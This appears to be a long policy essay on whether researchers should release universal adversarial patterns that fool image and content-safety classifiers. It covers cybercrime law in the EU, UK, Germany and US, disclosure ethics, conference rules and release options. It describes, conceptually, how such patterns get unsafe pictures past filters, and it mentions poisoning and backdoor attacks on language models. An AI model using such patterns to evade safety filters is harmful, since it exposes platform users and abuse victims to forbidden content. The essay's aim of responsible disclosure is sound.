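European countries make it an offence to supply hacking tools. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty, requires its members to have such an offence, and a 2013 EU directive sets out a similar one. The table compares these with British and German law.

| Provision | What it covers | Is a pixel pattern covered? | Intent required | Protection for testing |
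|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | A device, including a computer program, designed or adapted primarily for certain computer crimes; passwords and similar access data | Unclear | That someone use it for one of those crimes | Excludes authorised testing and protection of systems |
| Directive 2013/40/EU, Article 7 | A computer program designed or adapted primarily for such crimes; passwords and similar access data | Probably not | That someone use it for one of those crimes | Recitals on legitimate tools and mandated testing |
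| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Any "article", including electronic data | Yes | That someone use it for a computer crime or, for supply, a belief that this is likely | None specific to research |
| German Criminal Code, section 202c | Programs whose purpose is certain computer crimes; passwords and security codes | Probably not | Intent to prepare such a crime, which can include knowingly accepting the risk of one | A 2009 ruling that narrows the offence |

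A pattern is data, but it isn't a program in the usual sense. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *UN Cybercrime Convention, Budapest Convention and Second Additional Protocol* (2025) gives a newer UN treaty's definition of a program as data that can "cause an information and communications technology system to perform a function". A classifier performs its function whether or not a picture contains the pattern, and the pattern changes only the classifier's answer.

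Article 7 of the 2013 directive, headed *Tools used for committing offences*, mentions only programs and access data, whereas the Budapest Convention also mentions devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/713* (2019), on payment fraud, is much broader and refers to "a device or an instrument, computer data or any other means". This suggests that EU lawmakers mention computer data explicitly when they mean to cover it, which is a good argument that the 2013 directive doesn't cover patterns. National laws can still go further, because the 2013 directive sets only a minimum.

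This emphasis on programs could lead the law to treat two files differently even though they defeat the same filter. A trained generator of the kind Nakka and Salzmann used comes with code that runs it, so it looks much more like a program than a fixed pattern does.

All four provisions also depend on an underlying crime. In the Budapest Convention, the underlying crimes are illegal access, illegal interception, and interference with data or systems. If fooling a filter is none of these, a pattern made for that purpose isn't a prohibited tool, whatever its form. System interference can include "inputting" data, but only if this seriously hinders the system. As under the CFAA, a campaign of false alarms that halted a service would fit the offence better than a few pictures the filter missed.

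The Convention also covers a tool only if it is designed or adapted "primarily" for crime. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001) presents this word as a compromise that will usually exclude tools with both lawful and criminal uses, although the report isn't an authoritative interpretation. This exclusion would normally apply to a pattern computed to measure a network's robustness, but it might not apply to one advertised as a way past a particular service's filter.

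According to the recitals to the 2013 directive, which the Cyber Policy Portal reproduces, a tool well suited to crime may still have a legitimate purpose, such as testing a system's security. The directive therefore requires a direct intention that somebody use the tool for an offence, rather than just knowledge that misuse is possible.

British law is wider in two respects. Section 3A defines an "article" to include any program or data held in electronic form, which plainly covers a pattern. The section also applies to a person who supplies an article "believing that it is likely" that someone will use it for a computer crime, even if the supplier hopes nobody will. Since 2015 it has also covered people who obtain an article to use in such a crime themselves. The government's notes on *Obtaining articles for purposes relating to computer misuse* connect this change to the EU directive.

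Under their guidance, British prosecutors should consider who received an article when judging what its supplier believed. The guidance distinguishes sending the article to a closed, vetted list of security professionals from posting it openly. A researcher who posts a working pattern on a public website is therefore in a weaker position than one who sends it to the operators concerned.

The underlying British offence is probably also easier to prove than a CFAA violation. Section 3 of the same Act covers unauthorised acts that are intended to impair "the operation of any program", or that are reckless about whether they will. Uploading a picture that makes a filter give wrong answers arguably impairs the filter's operation. A defendant could say that the upload was authorised because the service invites people to upload pictures. But in *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a court held that a company's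 general consent to receiving emails didn't extend to half a million sent to disrupt its system. A prosecutor could say the same of a picture made to defeat a filter. The defendant could reply that the filter ran normally and made one of the many mistakes that every filter makes. No British court has decided between these arguments.

The German offence is narrower. Section 202c covers preparation for spying on data or intercepting it, and other sections extend it to preparation for altering data and sabotaging computers. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court addressed the fear that the section would outlaw common security tools. It held that the section covers a program only if its developer intended a criminal use and that purpose shows in the program itself or in the way the developer distributes it. A pattern may not count as a program at all, in which case a court would not need to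 consider its purpose.

### A stranger's later use

Anyone who downloads a published pattern and uses it on a service is in the same position under the CFAA and the Computer Misuse Act as the researcher who tested it there, but without a research purpose. Often the more serious crime lies in what the picture shows, and it is a crime whether or not the picture had to get past a filter. For example, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime in the United States to publish intimate images of someone without their consent.

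A researcher who releases the file might be an accomplice to crimes that others commit with it. US law punishes a person who aids a crime as if they had committed it, but only if they intended to help the crime succeed. The Supreme Court has recently been unwilling to infer that intent from supplying something to the general public. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), it held that social media companies hadn't aided a terrorist attack merely because the attackers' organisation used their platforms like everyone else. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), it dismissed Mexico's claim that US gun makers aided trafficking by selling to dealers while knowing that some guns would reach criminals. Both were civil suits under particular statutes, but the Court drew on general principles of criminal law.

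These cases favour a researcher who publishes a pattern for everyone and has no contact with the person who misuses it. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), however, an appeals court held that the First Amendment didn't bar a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers. A murderer had followed the manual, and his victims' families sued. The publisher conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it had intended criminals to use the book. A researcher who wrote that a pattern was for getting forbidden pictures onto a named platform would supply the same kind of evidence of intent.

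Negligence requires no intent, but the claimant would have to show that the researcher owed a duty to people they had never met, and that a stranger's deliberate crime didn't break the chain of causation. Courts have also been reluctant to treat information as a defective product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide, and the court held that the publisher wasn't liable. This argument against liability is weaker for a ready-to-use pattern file than for a paper, because the file is less like a book.

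In Britain, the Serious Crime Act 2007 also makes it an offence to do something capable of assisting a crime while believing that the crime will happen and that the act will assist it. People who acted reasonably in the circumstances have a defence. German law requires an accomplice to intend to help with a particular crime, at least in outline, which would be hard to show for someone who posted a file publicly.

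### Protection for researchers

Calo and colleagues noted in 2018 that the CFAA has no exception for research, and Congress doesn't appear to have added one since. But in May 2022, the US Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research (*Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*). The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, but they must avoid harming anyone and use what they learn primarily to make that class of product or service safer.

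Classifiers' vulnerability to adversarial inputs probably counts as a security flaw. Siva Kumar and colleagues mention that CERT, a US centre that tracks software flaws, has issued a general warning about it. They also mention that the National Vulnerability Database lists an attack in which researchers copied an email filter's model and used the copy to get messages past the filter. A researcher who tests an image filter with a few hundred pictures on their own account would seem to meet the policy's conditions. Publishing a working pattern before the operator could respond would make it harder to show that the test was designed to avoid harm.

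The policy has no effect on civil suits under the CFAA, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes. It also doesn't bind state prosecutors, who have their own computer-crime laws, and a later administration can withdraw it. The department now keeps the announcement in its online archive, with a warning that the contents may be outdated. Archiving the announcement doesn't repeal the policy, but anyone relying on the policy would need to check the department's current manual for prosecutors.

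A company that sues under the CFAA has to show one of several listed harms, usually a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, which can include the cost of investigating the incident. A company could spend that much investigating a few unusual images, but it would first have to prove that the researcher had broken the law.

Some European countries are moving towards protecting researchers by statute. In December 2025 Portugal changed its cybercrime law so that it doesn't punish researchers who look for vulnerabilities in the public interest. To qualify, they must not seek payment beyond their normal professional income, do more than the search requires or disrupt the service. They must also promptly report what they find, which makes coordinated disclosure part of the legal defence.

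Germany's justice ministry drafted a similar exemption in 2024, but the governing coalition collapsed before parliament could pass it. The next coalition promised in 2025 to give security researchers legal certainty. Britain's security minister said in December 2025 that the government was looking at a statutory defence for researchers under the Computer Misuse Act, but neither this statement nor the German promise gives researchers a defence in court.

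The UN Cybercrime Convention opened for signature in October 2025 and needs 40 ratifications to come into force. Its offence of supplying tools closely follows the one in the Budapest Convention and likewise excludes authorised testing. Authorised testing is a narrow category, since most researchers who have tried perturbations on commercial services don't mention asking the operators first.

These protections are for people who look for flaws and report them, and none clearly covers someone who publishes a pattern that others can use.

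### The operator's duty to resist

EU law also places a duty on some of the companies whose classifiers people attack. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that use "adversarial examples", which the Act describes as inputs designed to make a model make a mistake.

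This duty was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but it hasn't started yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law has postponed the high-risk rules. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, for example in hiring or policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

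Article 15 sets no maximum fooling rate and doesn't say which attacks a provider has to test. The choice of attacks matters because a defence against known patterns may not stop new ones, as the 2016 retraining experiment showed. Technical standards may eventually specify both. Until they do, a provider could test a system against one published pattern and claim to have addressed the problem.

Most content-safety classifiers will fall outside Article 15 because content moderation isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The Digital Services Act comes closer to covering them. It requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks their services create, including how their moderation systems and deliberate manipulation of the service affect those risks. A known pattern that defeats a platform's filter seems to belong in that assessment, although the Digital Services Act doesn't mention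 adversarial images.

US federal law has no equivalent of Article 15, and the CFAA expressly bars suits under it for negligently designed software. Calo and colleagues argued that a company that fails to anticipate this kind of trickery acts as unfairly as one with poor conventional security. The Federal Trade Commission, which pursues companies for inadequate security, could act under its existing powers if it accepted that argument.

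## The ethics and practice of release

The law leaves most decisions about releasing a universal pattern to the researchers who compute it and the conferences that publish their work. Both have mostly favoured openness, and many patterns are already public.

### What is already public

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues released the code for their 2016 paper "to encourage reproducible research", along with a video of a universal perturbation fooling a classifier on a smartphone. They also warn in the paper that attackers could exploit such perturbations, because adding one to a picture is easy and detecting it is fairly hard.

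Later teams released finished files as well as code. In *DAmageNet*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019) offered 96,020 altered ImageNet pictures for download. Various networks had error rates of up to 90% on them. A second version, described in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet* (2020), has 50,000. Both titles use "universal" to describe pictures that fool many networks. Each picture has its own perturbation, so the collection doesn't give an attacker a single pattern to add to other pictures.

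*ImageNet-Patch* (2022) is closer to a reusable attack. It presents a set of patches that cover part of a picture and work on different networks, and reports tests on 127 models. In 2025 Huang and colleagues released X-TransferBench, a collection of ready-made universal patterns, some of which steer a system's output towards a chosen description. They knew of no similar public collection, but individual patterns were already easy to get. In their experiments, they used patterns from six earlier methods. They say they took these from the projects' official repositories, and they thank one researcher for supplying a set.

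A paper can also distribute an altered picture by printing it. Xu and colleagues released their code and included an altered picture as a figure, inviting readers to take a screenshot and check that it works.

None of these papers documents misuse, but they were published with the files, so they couldn't have covered later use. Misuse would also be hard to notice, because filters miss many harmful pictures even without an attack, and an operator has little reason to check each missed picture for a known pattern. A lack of reported cases would therefore be weak evidence that nobody has misused the files.

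### The case for release and the case against it

Other researchers can check a result most directly if they have the pattern itself. Recomputing it from a description takes time and may produce a different pattern, since even the order of the training pictures can change the result. Public files also make it easier to compare methods on the same networks, as Huang and colleagues did.

Developers can use the files to test their own systems. *ImageNet-Patch* notes that computing patches takes a lot of processing power and careful tuning, and that a badly tuned attack can make a network look more robust than it is. A ready-made set gives a quick, approximate test, although passing it is only weak evidence that a system will resist new patterns.

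Publication also warns people who rely on a vulnerable system. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) defends releasing attack code on the grounds that secrecy would leave practitioners unaware of threats that determined attackers could find for themselves. But researchers can warn operators without publishing the direction itself, because a table of error rates is enough to show an operator that its type of filter is vulnerable. If the operator doubts the claim, researchers can send the direction privately.

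Supporters of release also argue that a new file adds little risk when the method is already public. A rough check of this claim is possible using results from Huang and colleagues, who tested old and new patterns on nine CLIP encoders and eight image datasets and measured how much of its original accuracy each encoder lost.

| Pattern | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best from a 2018 method | 40.7% |
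| Best from a 2023 method | 42.0% |
| Best from a 2024 method | 51.6% |
| Simple pattern that Huang and colleagues computed on one encoder | 48.4% |
| Huang and colleagues' best pattern | 75.6% |

The comparison is approximate because the patterns may not all have had the same budget. It suggests that someone who could compute the simple pattern would have gained only about three percentage points by downloading the best pattern from 2024, but 27 by downloading the best from 2025. For someone who could not compute it and depends entirely on what others release, the new collection raised the best available result from 52% to 76%.

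Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, think researchers should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" rather than argue that their own paper adds little to what others have published or soon will. This matters because small additions accumulate. In the table, no step between 2018 and 2024 added more than ten points, yet the best pattern of 2025 did nearly twice as much damage as the best one from 2018.

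The main argument against release is that a finished pattern takes no skill to use, works on many pictures and can't be recalled. The harm it can do also depends partly on systems built after its release. The 2018 pattern in the table came from an object classifier, three years before OpenAI released CLIP, so its creators couldn't have tested it on the encoders it later disrupted. Its effect on many ordinary photographs was modest, with a loss of 24% on ImageNet, and the results include no comparison with random noise.

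Huang and colleagues believe that the benefits of publishing far outweigh the risks. They hope their collection will help people design defences before CLIP encoders come into wide use in safety-critical settings. For content-safety classifiers, those defences would come after CLIP's adoption, because it is already the backbone of four of the five conventional classifiers in *UnsafeBench*.

### Why software's disclosure norms may not fit

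Many AI researchers take their views on disclosure from software security. Shevlane and Dafoe describe this habit in the 2019 debate over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages because of concerns about misuse. OpenAI called the delay "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing the security term, and critics of the delay used the same comparison to argue for immediate release. Researchers at the University of Washington published Grover, a model that writes fake news, reasoning that attackers could build their own and defenders needed one to study.

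Disclosure often works well for software because a vendor can usually write a patch within weeks and distribute it through automatic updates, and the patch removes the flaw completely. Attackers could often have found the flaw anyway, so secrecy would have protected users only for a while.

Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that these conditions hold for much AI research. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are hard to change. Criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the phone, for example, exploited the habit of recognising people by voice. This reason hardly applies to universal directions, which exploit a weakness in a classifier. But Shevlane and Dafoe also list factors that help decide whether a disclosure favours attackers or defenders, and several of these distinguish universal directions from ordinary software flaws.

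| Question | Typical software flaw | Universal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, because flaws are plentiful and fairly easy to find | Skilled attackers often would; others would need someone to share it |
| What else do they need? | Sometimes only a ready-made program, sometimes much more | Almost nothing for a fixed pattern |
| Would defenders know anyway? | Often not, because many flaws are hidden | They can know of the general weakness but not how it affects their own filter |
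| Is there a good fix? | Usually a patch that removes the flaw | Retraining reduces the weakness, often with some loss of accuracy |
| Can the fix reach everyone? | Usually, through updates | Easily for a hosted filter, poorly for downloaded copies |

The answers to the first two questions determine who gains most from a release. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are capable enough to use a piece of knowledge but not to discover it themselves. A paper's central idea mostly helps skilled people, while code helps those with less skill, and a trained model helps people who can't afford the computing power to train one. A universal pattern is most like the trained model, because it has already been computed. With their smallest set of surrogates, Huang and colleagues needed between 0.3 and 8 days on one graphics processor to compute a pattern. A specialist could manage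 that, but anyone who can add two images together can use a released file without computing the pattern or learning how to.

Releasing a direction without saying how far to push each image along it gives little extra protection. In Choi and Farnia's experiments, adding the same multiple of the direction to every image worked almost as well as choosing a separate multiple for each.

Knowledge of an attack does not always help to build a defence. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a centrifuge for enriching uranium, whose design does not help anyone build a better bunker. Releasing universal patterns gives defenders some help, but developers who retrain a classifier need patterns computed on that classifier, so patterns from another one are of limited use to them.

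A file helps an operator detect its pattern. The operator can measure how much each incoming picture overlaps with the pattern. An average ImageNet picture has an ℓ2 norm of about 50,000, so its overlap with a random direction is typically about 130. A pattern with the full 2016 budget adds 2,000, or about 15 times as much. This calculation is optimistic, because real patterns, unlike random directions, share some structure with ordinary pictures, and cropping or resizing would make a match harder to find. The method also detects only the known pattern, and an operator can use it with a private copy of the file.

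The biggest difference from software is probably how hard it is to spread a fix. A company that runs its own filter can replace it for all its users at once. Downloaded copies of a backbone are more like the master-key systems that Shevlane and Dafoe discuss. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key to one door. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, one building at a time. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing a flaw was normal.

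On Shevlane and Dafoe's factors, release looks reasonable when one operator controls the affected filter and can replace it. The case for release is much weaker when many people run their own copies of a vulnerable backbone. Shevlane and Dafoe consider only deliberate misuse and leave out the scientific value of openness, so their factors aren't enough to decide whether to release.

### What researchers report doing

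*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) examines how researchers who attack or defend language technology handle these questions. It checks 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 for discussions of ethics and misuse, reports of coordinated disclosure, and usable code.

Of the 80 papers, 41 didn't discuss ethics, and only 37% mentioned misuse. Papers on adversarial attacks mentioned it less often than those on backdoors, which are weaknesses planted during training. Researchers also disagreed about what counted as a risk. Some who proposed defences said nobody could misuse their work, while another team warned that attackers might study its defence to get around it.

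None of the 80 papers clearly reported coordinated disclosure, though some teams may have given private notice without mentioning it. Others may have had nobody to notify, since many papers attacked BERT and other older public models, which often have no active maintainer. Lent and colleagues add that fixing a weakness in a model may require expensive retraining instead of a short patch. Researchers are also expected to test many models, and contacting each provider takes time.

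Lent and colleagues found no usable code for 36% of the papers, which they also consider a failing. They think attackers will make time to rebuild an attack from its description, but busy defenders often can't. They recommend notifying those affected 60 to 90 days before publication, then releasing code where appropriate and explaining any decision to withhold it.

The survey's explanations for the lack of disclosure probably apply to vision research too, although its percentages don't, because the sample came entirely from language-technology venues. Vision researchers also test many old public networks, and a universal pattern can affect systems whose owners they have never heard of. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a review of attacks on both images and text, finds that some teams release code openly while others impose an embargo. It advises researchers to consider contacting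 providers first, especially if an attack transfers to closed systems in use.

Acknowledging that work could be misused doesn't necessarily make researchers more cautious about releasing it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on language-model agents that carry out cyberattacks. Half released source code or prompts, and 70% of those acknowledged that the work was dual-use, compared with 44% of the papers that withheld them. Chance could explain part of that gap, since each group had only 27 papers.

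### Conference rules

Security conferences now require authors to address both ethics and openness, and the two can conflict. USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy* requires authors to share data and code, and the organisers can reject even an accepted paper if its authors don't. The 2026 USENIX rules allow exceptions for ethical concerns, and their example is zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that the vendor doesn't yet know about. Authors who withhold something still have to give a satisfactory reason and share the rest.

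A pattern that defeats filters in use is much like a zero-day exploit, so its creators could probably justify withholding it. They would still be expected to release other material such as their evaluation code. USENIX also asks authors to make files available during review or explain why they can't. This matters for a pattern like this because each copy makes the file harder to control.

USENIX requires final papers for its 2026 security conference to include separate appendices on ethics and open science. The ethics appendix must analyse how the research affects different groups of people, or justify another approach. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) explains the reasons for this requirement, including the risk that publishing tools or methods will help attackers. For a pattern that defeats a content filter, the affected groups would include the service's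 users, the moderators who deal with what the filter misses, and the people shown in abusive pictures. ACM CCS, another major security conference, adopted the same ethics policy for 2026.

Vision and machine-learning conferences have generally asked for less. In recent years CVPR, where the 2016 paper on universal perturbations eventually appeared, has encouraged authors to discuss possible harms without requiring a full ethics analysis. ICML has required an impact statement since 2024, but authors who see no particular concern can use a standard sentence. The NeurIPS checklist includes a question about safeguards for data and models with a high risk of misuse. Huang and colleagues defended their collection in a one-paragraph ICML impact statement.

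Reviewers could scrutinize the same universal pattern differently depending on where its creators submit the paper. A security conference would expect them to explain whom its release might harm, while a vision conference might not.

### Patterns that protect people

Some people have good reasons to fool a classifier. In 2020 researchers at the University of Chicago released Fawkes, a program that slightly alters a person's photographs before they are posted online. If someone trains a face-recognition system on the altered photographs, it learns a misleading version of the person's face and may fail to recognise that person in an unaltered picture.

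Fawkes computes a separate change for each photograph. *OPOM* (Zhong and Deng, 2022) instead computes one "mask" per person, which works on all of that person's pictures. The mask is a universal perturbation for one person's photographs, and adding it to a new one takes almost no effort.

One argument for public release is that protective tools are meant for people without specialist skills, so limiting them to approved researchers would defeat their purpose. But the same tools can hide people whom others have good reason to look for, such as someone who was banned from a service for harassment and returns under a false name.

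Open release also creates a problem for tools that protect photographs from face recognition. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021), Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that people can't change a photograph once somebody has copied it, but a developer can retrain a face-recognition system later. A developer with access to the protective tool can train on pictures altered with it. A single public pattern for everyone would be particularly easy to counter, because the developer could subtract it. A protected photograph also has to resist every system that examines it for years, whereas a pattern used against a content filter has to work only once, at upload.

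This makes release less useful for protection and more useful for evasion than it first appears. It also shows that a rule against publishing all universal perturbations would be too broad, because researchers can judge a mask that hides one person's face separately from a pattern that gets other people's pictures past a filter.

### Ways to release a result

Researchers have several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

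| Option | What an unskilled person can use | What other researchers can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | The finished pattern | Everything | Nobody can take it back |
| Method without files | Nothing at first | The result, if they recompute the pattern | A skilled person can rebuild and share it |
| Delayed release | Nothing until the delay ends | Everything, but later | Useful only if somebody fixes the filters in time |
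| Access on request | Nothing unless a copy leaks | Everything, if approved | Somebody has to vet each request |
| Private notice to vendors | Nothing | Nothing until a paper follows | Unknown users of a backbone hear nothing |
| Summary results only | Nothing | Whether the figures are consistent | Readers have to trust the figures |

Some teams add conditions to a full release. The code for *DroidBreaker* (2026), an attack on malware detectors for Android phones, comes with disclaimers, usage guidelines and a licence that forbids harmful uses. These conditions may discourage careless users, but someone willing to commit a crime with the code is unlikely to respect its licence. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* restricts its code to defensive research, but releases it under the MIT licence, which contains no such restriction.

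A paper can reveal a fixed adversarial pattern even if the researchers withhold the file. The pattern is the difference between the altered picture and the original, so readers can recover it if the paper prints both at full quality. Researchers who want to withhold a pattern also have to withhold such pairs of pictures.

A delay is useful only if people use it to fix the problem. For a hosted filter, the 60 to 90 days that Lent and colleagues recommend may be enough to retrain a small classifier or add a check for the pattern. The delay won't help users of a copy that no one maintains. Defenders may have very little time after publication. Lent and colleagues cite a finding that, among software flaws that were widely exploited, attackers exploited more than half within a day of disclosure.

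Access on request has worked informally. For a time, researchers could get the largest version of Grover by emailing its creators, and Huang and colleagues thanked the researcher who supplied them with patterns. However, vetting strangers is harder than answering colleagues' requests, and one leaked copy has the same effect as full release.

Private notice works better if companies prepare for it. In Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules*, someone who co-wrote the guide to stakeholder analysis said that security teams should recognise good-faith research, provide a channel for reports and commit to response times.

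Researchers can report a vulnerability privately and publish only part of their work. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) tested AI agents on software flaws that weren't yet public. The researchers reported the flaws privately and published anonymised outcomes, but withheld the targets, the instructions for exploiting the flaws and the full records of what the agents did. Other researchers can reproduce the overall analysis but can't easily repeat the experiments, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

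An operator could judge the danger of a universal pattern from the separate rates of misses and false alarms it causes, the perturbation budget, and a comparison with random noise. The researchers could give the pattern file to one independent team to verify the figures, rather than circulate it.

### Two cases

One team might have a universal direction for VGG-19, an old ImageNet network. Another might have one that makes several content-safety classifiers in current use pass many of the unsafe pictures they previously flagged, though no known study has tested such a direction.

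| Question | Old ImageNet network | Several filters in use |
|---|---|---|
| Could attackers get it anyway? | Yes, since code and similar patterns have been public for years | Skilled attackers perhaps, others probably not |
| What could they do with it? | Mislabel objects on a network that few services still need | Get forbidden pictures past filters with almost no effort |
| Can anyone fix the weakness? | There is little need to | Operators of hosted filters can reduce it; some downloaded copies may never change |
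| Whom should the team warn? | Nobody in particular | The operators, the backbone's maintainer and a body such as CERT |
| Who needs the file? | Researchers who compare methods | Operators and a few independent testers |

The first team has a good case for full release, but it should test the direction on current systems first. VGG-19's pattern transferred well between networks in 2016, and Huang and colleagues found that a pattern from a 2018 method still affected modern encoders. The team could compare its direction with random noise of the same size on a few open filters. If the direction caused clearly more misses, the team would be in the second team's position. If it didn't, an untested filter might still be vulnerable, but withholding one more pattern from an old network would do little to protect that filter.

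The second team should start by notifying operators privately. It could give the file to those who can test their own filters and look for the pattern in uploads. After an agreed delay, it could publish summary results but withhold the pattern itself. Even if the best-known operators have fixed their filters by then, other copies would remain vulnerable. How much of the method to publish depends on how the team found the direction. If a standard attack produced it, describing that attack in general terms would give attackers little help. If it took a new technique, the details would help skilled attackers make their own patterns. Posting a working file would also expose the team to more legal risk than publishing the paper.

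Two developments could change this advice. If all the affected filters used one backbone and nearly everyone had moved to a robust replacement, releasing the file would do much less harm. If someone else published a similar pattern, secrecy would lose most of its value, and the team should warn users quickly and publicly.

Deciding whether to name a filter is harder when nobody maintains it. People who still use it can't be warned privately, but a public warning would also show attackers which filter to target. Lent and colleagues describe a similar dilemma from earlier work on research ethics, in which an implanted medical device has a flaw and its manufacturer has gone out of business. Patients have a right to know about the flaw, but telling them may cause distress without making them safer. Users of an abandoned filter can protect themselves more easily than those patients, because they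 can usually switch to another filter. That favours naming the filter while withholding the pattern.
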